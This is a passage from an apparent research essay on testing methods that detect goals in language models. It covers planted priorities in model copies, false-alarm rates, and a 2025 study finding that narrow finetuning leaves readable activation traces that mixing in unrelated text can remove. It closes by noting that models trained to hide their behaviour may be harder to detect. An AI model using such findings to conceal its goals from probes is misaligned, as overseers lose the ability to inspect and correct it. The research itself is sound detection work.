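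| Effort for preferred outcomes | Single-order copies work harder for outcomes they rank highly | No difference in their work |

Counting cycles would almost certainly fail as a test for unity, because both kinds of copy give orderly answers within the survey, but it could still measure coherence. The effort test matters most for interpreting the writing contest, where models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred. If a model trained to pursue an outcome across many kinds of work also wrote no better for it, the contest's null result would be weak evidence about whether other models have goals. Researchers could check the persona tests in the same way by planting a priority in only one persona.

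One copy of each kind wouldn't be enough to estimate error rates. If a test made no mistakes on ten setting-dependent copies, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If it made none on 30 copies, that limit would fall to about 10%. Each copy would need its own training data, because 30 copies that shared one mistake would count as only one case.

### Planted goals may be too easy to find

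Passing these tests wouldn't guarantee that a method works on ordinary models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 specially trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers compared each model's internal activity before and after that training, while it read the first few words of unrelated web pages. The difference often revealed the subject of the training. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking showed activity related to cooking whatever it read.

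An AI investigator that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models. The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, caused by training examples that all concern the same thing. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces, but sometimes the models then learned the intended lesson less well. The researchers warn that models trained on such narrow data may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

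This is a particular problem for probes and other methods that read internal activity. They might detect a planted priority for candour because thousands of similar training examples changed that activity in a detectable way, but miss a priority that formed gradually across all of a model's training. Planted goals can also usually be described in a sentence, whereas ordinary training could produce many overlapping priorities with no clear boundaries between settings. The maze network is a better example because nobody planted its attraction to the corner, but it is tiny and its environment contains little besides walls and cheese.

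Failures are therefore more informative than successes. If a method can't find a simple priority that researchers have trained into a model and confirmed in its behaviour, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in an ordinary model. Models trained to hide their behaviour are an exception, since their goals may be harder to detect than those of a model whose training never rewarded concealment.
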